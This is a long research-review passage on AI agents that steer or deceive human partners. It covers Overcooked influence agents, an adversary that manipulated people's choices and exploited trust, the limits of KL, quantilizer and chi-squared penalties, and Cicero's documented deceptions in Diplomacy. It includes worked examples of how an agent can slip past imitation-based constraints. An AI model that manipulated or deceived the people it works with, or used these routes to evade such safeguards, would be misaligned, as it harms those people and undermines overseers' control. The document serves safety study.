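Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Overcooked agents to do something very similar. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, without a simulator or practice with people. Their algorithm estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimates for actions that don't appear in the records.

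The method can combine parts of different recorded games. Suppose a player in one game picks up a plate by mistake and puts it on a counter. In another game, a player picks up a plate within reach and delivers a soup. From the second game, the agent learns to assign a high value to situations with a plate near its partner, and training passes part of that value back to the action of putting the plate there. The agent can learn to place a plate where its partner is likely to pick it up and deliver a soup, even if no recorded player ever did this on purpose.

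In their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules. In another five games, one player also earned a small reward, unknown to the partner, for moving ingredients to counters. The agents then had to solve new tasks. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people took part in the tests, with 30 rounds of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen.

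The offline agent scored higher on average than an agent cloned from all the games, an agent cloned from the ten best games and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In one round, the offline agent put a plate near its partner and left to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this sequence appeared nowhere in the records.

A second experiment aimed at more lasting changes. The researchers recorded 20 games in each of two other kitchens. In these games, one player knew that pure tomato soups counted double, and the other player knew only that they lacked some information. A network learned to summarize the partner's current strategy from the last four situations, and the agent used this summary to choose its actions. In one example, the agent blocked the way to the onions while its partner seemed to be heading there, then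 went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. When playing with people, this agent outscored agents that lacked the summary.

To check that the gain came from influence, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a script that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All methods then scored about the same, so the better agent's advantage probably did not come from cooking skill alone. They also report that teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because the pots start empty and people need time to get used to a partner. The sample of ten people is also small.

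The experiment bears on whether staying close to human behavior limits how much an agent steers people. The algorithm discourages actions that people did not take in similar situations, yet the agent combined ordinary steps into a strategy that none of them had used.

The steering helped the team here, at least by the researchers' scoring. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability does damage if the agent has the wrong objective or doesn't know what people value.

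### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried to steer people toward goals that were not their own. For each of three tasks, they trained a neural network on people's choices under normal conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this model, and used the adversary on new people.

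In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and it aimed to make people prefer a target square chosen in advance. It placed rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square.

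In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the person's responses.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

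| Task | People used to train the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time (even choice: 50%) |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than with random or fair repayments |
| Trust game, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with the other two |

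All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The effect in the second task is modest, but the adversary had very few ways to influence people. The first adversary did only slightly better with the model than with people. The model chose the target 76.4 percent of the time, so most of what the adversary had learned also worked on people.

That adversary never gave false feedback. Every smiling face was worth a cent, but the way the adversary placed the rewards made one square look better than another that held just as many. This would probably fail with people who knew how it placed them. It is unclear whether participants lost money. Someone who chose at random would collect about 25 of the 50 rewards, and someone who mostly chose the target square might collect nearly all of its 25. The method therefore looks like manipulation, though it seems to have done little or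 no harm.

In the trust game, the adversary that maximized its own earnings began with generous repayments to win the investors' trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It arrived at this plan without a programmer specifying it, because people invest more after a generous repayment and generosity at the end earns the adversary nothing.

Knowledge of people in particular was essential. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two squares against a simple learning algorithm. It steered that algorithm to the target 73 percent of the time, but steered the model of human choices there only 58 percent of the time.

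### From prediction to steering

An agent that coordinates with people has to predict how they will respond to its actions, and it can use the same predictions to steer them. Write P(b | a) for the probability that the partner does b after the agent does a, and u(a, b) for the resulting score. The expected score of action a is

Q(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. The agent's choice affects u(a, b) directly, and it also affects how the partner acts, through P(b | a). Maximizing Q makes use of both effects.

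Suppose a tomato soup is worth 40 points and an onion soup 20. If the path is clear, the partner fetches tomatoes with probability 0.2. If the agent blocks the onions, that probability rises to 0.7, but the agent loses time worth 5 points. Leaving the path clear is worth an average of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24 points. Blocking it is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 29 points, so the agent blocks the path even though nobody gave it the goal of controlling its partner.

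A natural reply is that an agent can predict what a person will do without making it an objective to change it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe proposals to hide an incentive from a system by having it plan as if its actions could not affect certain aspects of a person. In the example, the agent would use a probability of 0.2 for tomatoes whatever it does. Blocking is then worth 24 − 5 = 19 points, so the agent stands aside. It can still plan its own work around the prediction that its partner will probably fetch onions. Cicero partly does this already, because it treats its forecast of the other players as fixed when it chooses a move, but not when it filters messages. The two trust-game adversaries also support the reply, since they learned from the same human model and differed only in their objectives.

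But applying this remedy everywhere would make coordination impossible. A Hanabi hint is valuable only because it changes what the partner does, so an agent that ignored this effect would have no reason to give one. Designers would have to allow some kinds of influence, such as telling a partner which card to play, and exclude others, such as winning trust in order to exploit it. Where to draw the line depends partly on values. Drawing it is especially hard in Diplomacy, because the same message can arrange an alliance and leave the listener open to attack.

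Changing the planner also doesn't prevent steering that an agent learns without explicit predictions. If blocking the onions leads to higher scores during training, the agent will learn by trial and error to block them more often, even if no part of the program represents what the agent's partner will do.

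## How far a KL penalty can limit manipulative moves

Designers cannot remove an agent's ability to steer people without also making it a poor partner. They might instead limit the steering by keeping the agent's play close to human play. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People seldom make manipulative moves.
2. The KL penalty makes moves that people seldom make expensive.
3. A manipulative move seldom gains more than this price.

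If all three conditions hold, the agent will seldom manipulate anyone. Records of human games can show how often people manipulate each other. The KL formula gives the penalty for a rare move, and simple examples give a rough idea of how much the agent gains by making it.

### Strategies no person would try

Anchoring works best against strategies that people would never think of. If the anchor policy gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite, so no gain can offset it. An agent that learns by trial and error can find unfamiliar ways to influence people, who have little practice in resisting them. Dezfouli's adversary, for example, steered people's choices by timing the rewards.

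A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the Diplomacy planners also work from a shortlist of 30 or 35 likely actions, so they cannot choose any other action, however valuable it is.

Some other penalties would do worse than KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares it with total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has shifted between outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could take 10 percentage points from ordinary actions and give them all to the highest-scoring action, however rare it is among people. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely than under the anchor. If those actions are manipulative, even an anchor that copies people perfectly doesn't help.

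### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in a 2016 paper, offers a stricter guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted source, such as a human model, by expected score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the source takes each, instead of looking for the best action.

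If q is 1 percent, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was before. A trick that people try once in a million turns will therefore occur at most once in 10,000 turns. Expected harm can grow at most 100-fold, and this limit holds even if designers don't know which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer with this q has a KL divergence of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, but simply limiting the divergence to 4.6 nats gives much less protection. The divergence is an average, so an agent can spend all of it on a single trick. It could play the one-in-a-million trick 38 percent of the time, since

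0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln 0.62 ≈ 4.6 nats.

Cicero's value filter resembles a weak quantilizer, since it makes any message at most 1.6 times as likely. But even a strict limit on each choice allows a larger total change over many choices. The filter probably applies to about 20 messages per game, so it could make a particular series of messages up to 1.6²⁰ ≈ 12,000 times as likely. Cicero is unlikely to get close to that limit, because the filter scores each message by its effect on the current turn and does not select whole conversations.

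A quantilizer also gives little protection against things people do often. If people deceive someone on 5 percent of turns and those are their highest-scoring actions, a quantilizer with q = 5 percent will deceive someone every turn.

### The price of a rare move

Under piKL's rule, if people make one move r times less often than another, the agent is equally likely to choose either when the rarer move's value is λ ln r higher. Scores for the Diplomacy agents all run from 0 to 1, so this difference can be compared across them.

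| λ | Example | 10 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | 1,000,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | piKL, most human-like setting | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | piKL, weaker penalty | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 0.003 | Cicero's own moves | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | Diplodocus's own moves after the first turn | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |

In Hanabi, where a perfect game scores 25, the same λ is a much weaker penalty. The value of 0.1 that piKL3 used in training corresponds to about 0.004 on Diplomacy's scale.

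Suppose an agent holds 8 of Diplomacy's 34 supply centers, its ally holds 6, and four other players hold 5 each. If the game ended now, the agent would score 8²/(8² + 6² + 4 × 5²) = 0.32. Betraying its ally to take one center would raise this to 81/206 ≈ 0.39, a gain of about 0.073. Suppose also that people in this position keep the alliance 1,000 times as often as they attack their ally.

At λ = 0.1, the penalty of 0.69 far exceeds the gain from attacking, and the agent almost always keeps the alliance. At λ = 0.01, the penalty and the gain are nearly equal, so the two moves are about equally likely. At Cicero's λ, the gain is more than three times the penalty. The attack would still be worthwhile if people made it tens of billions of times less often than they kept the alliance, since e^(0.073/0.003) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰, and only the shortlist could then prevent it.

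This example leaves out what happens after the attack. The ally may retaliate, and other players may stop trusting the agent, so the attack is probably worth less than 0.073 in the long run. A smaller penalty would deter a planner that accounted for these losses, but Cicero's planner largely ignores the lost trust.

A λ slightly above 0.01 would deter this attack, but it would also make the agent weaker, as Jacob and colleagues found in their mixed pool of programs. The penalty also discourages good moves that people overlook, because it depends only on how rarely people make a move. It penalizes an unusually generous offer as much as an equally unusual betrayal.

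piKL's theorem gives even less reassurance. With scores between 0 and 1, its limit of 1/λ nats comes to 333 nats at Cicero's λ. An agent could stay within that limit and still always take an action with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

The theorem covers the case where an agent gains the whole range of scores by departing from human play, but an agent can rarely gain that much in a single turn. If it can gain at most 0.02 on a turn, it will diverge from human play by at most 0.02/0.003 ≈ 6.7 nats at Cicero's λ. But it could still always choose an action that people choose once in 800 turns.

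A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages rare moves only at some values of λ. At the values Diplodocus and Cicero used for most of their own moves, a small gain outweighs the penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues chose Diplodocus's low value deliberately, so it does not show that a stronger penalty would fail.

### Rare moves with enormous gains

The KL penalty for a move grows only with the logarithm of the move's rarity, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it however rare the move is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how severe this problem can be in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, the agent is a language model, a second model trained on people's judgments supplies the reward, and a KL penalty keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself. The reward is V + X, where V is what the designers want and X is an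 error.

The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this chance is 1/t². The earlier version of the model produces an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs, and these errors average 2,000. An agent that produces them once in 100 outputs gains about 20 points on average and diverges from the earlier version by 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average gain is the same, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

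Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, there are always policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If V is light-tailed, meaning its extreme values are much rarer, these policies end up no better on V than the model they started from. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

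This cannot happen in Diplomacy or Hanabi, because their scores have a maximum. Suppose people play a trick with probability q and the agent raises this to α. While α is small, the agent gains about α times the trick's value, and its KL divergence from human play is about α ln(α/q). Using the trick less often reduces the gain and the penalty by almost the same proportion, so the trick still has to be worth roughly λ ln(α/q) each time. Because scores are limited, the size of λ again decides whether the penalty deters the trick. This is not assured when rewards have no maximum, as with money earned from the people an agent talks to.

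Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They searched for texts with especially high rewards and calculated that an agent producing the best of these 1 percent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it could have missed some with even higher rewards.

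If V has no maximum and the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, weakening the penalty lets V rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice. They are probably not independent in Diplomacy, because the same persuasive message can help an alliance or prepare a betrayal.

### Deception made of ordinary moves

A deceptive plan can consist entirely of common moves, just as Hong's Overcooked agent could steer its partner with ordinary steps. In Diplomacy, suppose France prepares a surprise attack on Germany over five turns. It supports a German move, sends its fleet away, leaves the border empty, brings an army back and attacks. The anchor policy uses only the current board and gives these actions probabilities of 40, 50, 50, 30 and 20 percent.

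A rule against any move that people make less than 10 percent of the time would allow all five. An agent that always followed this plan would diverge by at most ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6 nats on any turn and by about 5.1 nats in total. At Cicero's λ, the penalty for the whole plan is 0.015, about a fifth of the value of one captured center in the earlier example.

Limiting the total divergence for each game seems better. The divergence over a whole game is the sum of the divergences at each action, a fact Kwa and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A limit of 3 nats per game would stop the agent from following the plan every time, but the agent could still follow it in about 70 percent of games. The same limit would also prevent much honest play, because an honest agent that plays decisively can diverge more than a deceptive one. For example, an agent that always picks a move people make half the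 time diverges by 0.69 nats per turn, or about 14 nats in 20 turns.

A KL penalty limits manipulation better if the anchor policy takes the history of the game as input. People who have cooperated for four turns might attack on the fifth only 2 percent of the time, even if they attack in similar board positions 20 percent of the time. An anchor that has learned this raises the divergence of the final attack from 1.6 to 3.9 nats. Cicero's anchor policy takes recent moves and conversations as input, so it can make part of this distinction. But the penalty for the attack applies only on the turn when it happens, and piKL does not include penalties from later turns in its estimated scores. The penalty therefore has no effect on the agent's earlier decision to start winning Germany's trust.

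### Penalizing unusual situations

Small departures from human behavior can add up to situations that people would avoid. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment. A program decided how much insulin to give, and its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. It learned to give only slightly less than the base policy, the trusted program it was meant to stay close to, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

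Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a reward that works for ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed usually means shorter trips in the situations that the base policy reaches. But a program that learned to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway, so cars already on the highway moved freely and the others never arrived.

They therefore compare how often the agent and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action. Their measure is the χ² divergence, which divides the agent's frequency by the base policy's, subtracts 1, and averages the result over what the agent does. If an event has base rate p and the agent makes it happen every time, the χ² divergence is 1/p − 1. The penalty uses the square root of this divergence, and it penalizes very rare events much more heavily than a KL penalty does. When the base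 rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the penalty grows from about 32 to 1,000, while the KL divergence only doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the reward and the true goal under the base policy, and measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

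Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent's reward rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent may be doing worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

They tested the penalties in four simulations and scored the results against the true goal. Each score is the median of five training runs, and higher is better.

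| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

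Penalties on actions prevented the collapse in every simulation. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the results stayed close to the base policy's, so the agents had learned almost nothing useful. Including situations in the penalty let them improve. These comparisons are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one that did best on the true goal, which designers who don't know the true goal could not do.

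None of the simulations involved manipulating anyone, and a Diplomacy version would have the additional problem that the board doesn't record trust. The penalty could detect that an agent places its armies beside undefended allies much more often than people do, but the units can stand in the same places whether France has just betrayed Germany or the two were always enemies. If a situation were defined to include every earlier promise as well, hardly any two games would share a situation.

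Laidlaw and colleagues avoid counting situations by training a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the base policy's. The same method could be used with conversations, but it guarantees only that the agent does no worse than its base policy. If that policy imitates people who deceive each other, the agent can deceive about as much as they do.

### Anchors that only approximate people

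All these calculations assume that the anchor policy's probabilities match what people do, but a clone's probabilities are only predictions. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent and people can both be close to the clone while the agent is very far from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, the clone gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent copies the clone. The agent's divergence from the clone is then zero and people's divergence from the clone is 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from people is infinite.

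A careful predictor has good reason not to rule such actions out, because it has little evidence of what people would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues show how an agent can exploit this uncertainty if its anchor uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

Any program that predicts the human records well can be extended with an instruction to maximize the agent's reward as soon as some new event occurs. Since the event has never happened, the longer program has predicted the records equally well. It has less weight only because each additional bit halves the weight. If the instruction takes 30 bits, an agent that follows it from then on diverges by at most 30 × ln 2 ≈ 21 nats in total, no matter how long it goes on maximizing its reward. More human data barely helps,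 because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a Diplomacy clone does not consider every possible program. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested the idea with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation. The agent wrote the teacher's side and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments). The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats.

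The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to fall silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Short turns also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. With 20 nats, the agent used a large part of its budget early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used little of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which compared the transcripts, rated ordinary Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

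With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do with a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would stay silent after a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from people's than from Mixtral's. When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell, but silence became more common with 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. An agent's behavior can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per action is low.

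The experiment shows that an agent can switch an imitation model to a simple behavior, in this case silence, with only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the most rewarding behavior is usually simple, which the theory also requires. Silence is also much simpler than most deception. But a rule such as "cooperate until the ally's border is empty, then attack" is fairly short, so a similar switch in Diplomacy is at least plausible.

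Their remedy is a more pessimistic anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behavior that is still plausible given the records. If three such models put the probability of a betrayal at 2, 0.1 and 0.001 percent, the anchor uses 0.001 percent. As long as one of the models is correct, the anchor never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, so the penalty is at least as strong as it would be if the anchor imitated people perfectly.

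The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. The researchers prove that it needs help less and less often, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such an anchor. The anchor would also protect only against things that people never attempt. Diplomacy players lie and attack their allies, and an anchor that predicted the players perfectly would still give those moves substantial probability.

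## Deception in human game records and in Cicero's play

How much an anchor policy can limit manipulation in Diplomacy depends on how often the people it imitates lie and attack their allies. The evidence comes from messages that players themselves labeled as lies and from orders that show when one ally attacked another.

### How often people lie

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 Diplomacy games with 84 players. Each game took over a month. The players marked each message they sent as truthful or as a lie.

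*Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts these lies into types and reports that "deceptive moves" make up less than 1.7 percent of all messages. The researchers tested a lie detector on 1,000 of the messages, 80 of which were lies. If that sample is typical, about 8 percent of all messages were lies of any kind.

An average player sent about 206 messages per game. At these rates, few messages were lies, but a player still told around 16 per game, of which at most three or four were deceptive moves.

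An average over all messages also hides how much the deception rate varies between situations. A KL penalty depends on the probability in the situation at hand, so it penalizes deception least where people deceive most. Suppose half of all deceptive messages are among the 3 percent of messages that people write just before attacking a neighbor. The rate there would be 0.85/3 ≈ 28 percent. An agent that always deceived its neighbor in this situation would diverge from human messages by ln(1/0.28) ≈ 1.3 nats, compared with 4.1 nats if the rate were 1.7 percent everywhere.

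In an online Q&A, Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best players lie very infrequently because lying destroys the trust they have built. They gave no figures, but if they are right, an anchor trained only on strong players' games would produce fewer lies.

### How often people betray their allies

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues studied 249 online games. They treated two players as friends if they repeatedly supported each other's units, and as enemies if one invaded the other or supported the other's enemy. Friendships that had lasted two seasons (game turns) ended 35 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those that had lasted ten or more. Only 7 percent of enemies made peace after two seasons of conflict, and 5 percent after more than ten.

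A player can turn on an ally without lying, so these are not rates of deception, but betrayal and lying often go together. In one of the games, Austria called Germany's plan perfect, thanked Germany warmly and then invaded. Niculae and colleagues also found that players who were going to betray an ally wrote more positive messages than players in similar alliances that lasted. A model that imitates human messages can learn to do the same.

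The figures do not give the probability of an attack on a particular turn, which may be much lower. But even a 2 percent probability under the anchor would do little to make Cicero less likely to attack, because its penalty is so weak.

The premise that people seldom manipulate each other therefore doesn't hold in Diplomacy, at least as a reason to trust the anchor. The rules encourage manipulation because only one player can win outright. Allies could settle for a shared result, but they often want the more prestigious solo victory, and an ally's undefended centers are the easiest to take.

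In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players share one score, so a player who misleads a partner usually loses points too. Records of these games should therefore contain very little deception for an anchor policy to copy. Staying close to human play is a better safeguard against deception in games like these, where people had little reason to deceive each other. An agent can still steer its partner, however, as Hong's agents did in Overcooked.

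### Twenty-four games with people and Cicero

An agent can also be more or less honest than the people it learned from. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, directly compares Cicero with human players. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Games typically lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes per turn. Unlike Cicero's opponents in its league games, these players all knew they were playing with a bot.

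Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they planned. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which other players were bots.

The instructions let people mark as lies broken promises, false claims about other players, evasive remarks about an alliance and anything else they felt was deceptive. Cicero cannot label its own messages this way, so the researchers needed two further measures that apply to both people and Cicero.

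Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany's final orders do not include that move, Germany has broken a commitment. If Germany moves to Sweden but before the conversation had planned to enter the North Sea, England has persuaded Germany. Human players entered their plans, and for Cicero the researchers used its intents instead.

A program trained on human-annotated examples extracted the moves from the messages. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 broken commitments. Experts agreed with 20 of these and found eight that it had missed. It was better at detecting persuasion, where 81 percent of the cases it flagged were correct and it found 72 percent of those the experts identified.

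### Deception and persuasion compared

People and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages, of which people wrote 7,395. People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, an average of 4.6 per person per game. The table's persuasion column gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion |
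|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report a marked-lie rate of 3.7 percent for people's messages to Cicero and 0.6 percent for their messages to each other, but they divide both counts by the total number of human messages. People sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Dividing each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of receiver reduces the difference from a factor of six to less than three.

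Cicero broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than people did, but it wrote about twice as many messages per game. The program flagged 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. Some of these are false alarms, which raise Cicero's count more because it writes more. If the false-alarm rate from the check applies equally to both, about 0.5 remain for each Cicero and 1.0 for each person. Cicero still appears to be the more reliable partner, but the program's errors are nearly as large as the difference between Cicero and people.

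The program also checks only moves, so it misses promises about relationships. In one example, Italy, played by a person, accepted Turkey's offer of an alliance and then deceived Turkey. The program did not detect the deception because no specific move contradicted the acceptance. People often lie about relationships, and Cicero may also break promises of this kind.

Both people and Cicero tried to persuade others in about 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Jonathan May, a co-author, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it knows which moves to make, but struggles to be convincing or duplicitous. This measure of persuasion doesn't distinguish good advice from tricks, and a player who follows a suggestion may have changed plans for another reason.

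The receivers were poor judges of honesty. They suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. They identified five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

### Recognizing Cicero

Players knew to look for a bot, and their guesses improved during the games. The researchers measured the guesses by F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. First-time opponents of Cicero reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero once they know such agents may be present.

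Most of the other players were bots, which made a high final score easier to reach. If the score measures how well people picked out Cicero, someone who accused every player would also have averaged roughly 0.8. People may have become better at telling humans from bots, or they may only have become more willing to accuse.

People lied to Cicero far more often than to each other, which is better evidence that they could tell it apart from human players. Such a gap would be unlikely if they had been guessing at random. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people felt free to lie to Cicero because they believed it does not hold grudges. So players can recognize an agent as an AI even if it sounds human, and lie to it more as a result.

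### How much the messages helped

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. It did much better than people in some positions, such as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people finished with 1.0. It did only slightly better as Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

To measure how much of this strength comes from talking, the researchers ran another 180 games with only copies of Cicero playing. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three could use full English in 60 games and could send only messages about game actions in another 60. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

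The researchers then estimated how each kind of message and each starting country affected the final number of centers. Messages about game actions had the highest estimate, adding only 0.2 centers compared with random messages (95 percent interval: −0.5 to 0.9), and none of the differences between kinds of message were statistically significant. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6).

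The baseline was random messages rather than silence, and all the listeners were copies of Cicero, which hardly react to extra messages. Cicero's messages may help it more when it plays with people, since they improved coordination in the league games. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Cicero needs skillful lies to win.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

The Cicero paper claims that the agent's dialogue was "largely honest and helpful", which allows for exceptions. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, made a stronger claim, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab", because its messages correspond to actions it currently plans.

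In the survey *AI Deception* (2023; published in the journal Patterns in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar". They searched its game transcripts and found examples of deception that the Cicero paper does not mention. In one game, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of an area between them, but soon suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement.

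Their definition of deception is broader than the one based on what the deceiver thinks. It requires a regular pattern of behavior that produces false beliefs in others and results from pursuing some outcome other than the truth. An agent can meet it without having beliefs or wanting anything.

Park and colleagues also give an example that a change of plan cannot explain. Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But Cicero's planner forecasts moves and has no information about girlfriends, so the dialogue model probably produced this false statement simply by imitating the excuses people give.

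### The North Sea case

Park and colleagues' strongest case comes from a game in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They describe three steps:

1. Cicero and Germany decided on an invasion of the North Sea, which lies next to England.
2. Cicero told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Once England believed this, Cicero reported to Germany that they were ready to attack.

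The conversation with Germany in the first step misled neither participant, but England could not see it. The promise in the second step gave England a false sense of safety, and the message in the third took advantage of it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero had not simply changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before making the promise to England.

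The developers reply that Cicero's messages reflect its current plan, which it may later change, so an agreement with Germany does not commit it to anything. When it wrote to England, it may have been planning a different move. But for replanning to explain all three steps, Cicero would have had to drop the attack before writing to England and take it up again afterwards, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

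Two other explanations fit Cicero's design better. A promise to help if someone invades may concern later turns. Cicero's intents for those turns only imitate people, so Lewis's statement does not fully cover such a promise. Or Cicero may have been planning the attack all along, and the dialogue model wrote what people usually write to a neighbor they are about to attack. The filter for messages that contradict the plan misses some of them.

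Whether the case counts as deception depends on the definition:

- It is a broken commitment if the invasion came and Cicero's orders did not include the promised defense. Cicero's reasons for making the promise don't matter.
- It fits the definition of Park and colleagues if it belongs to a regular pattern. Several selected examples make this plausible, but they do not give a rate.
- It is deception in the stricter sense, which depends on what the deceiver thinks, only if Cicero's plan already contradicted the promise when it wrote to England.
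- It is manipulation if Cicero also selected the promise for its effect on England, since the promise would not have worked if England had known about the attack.

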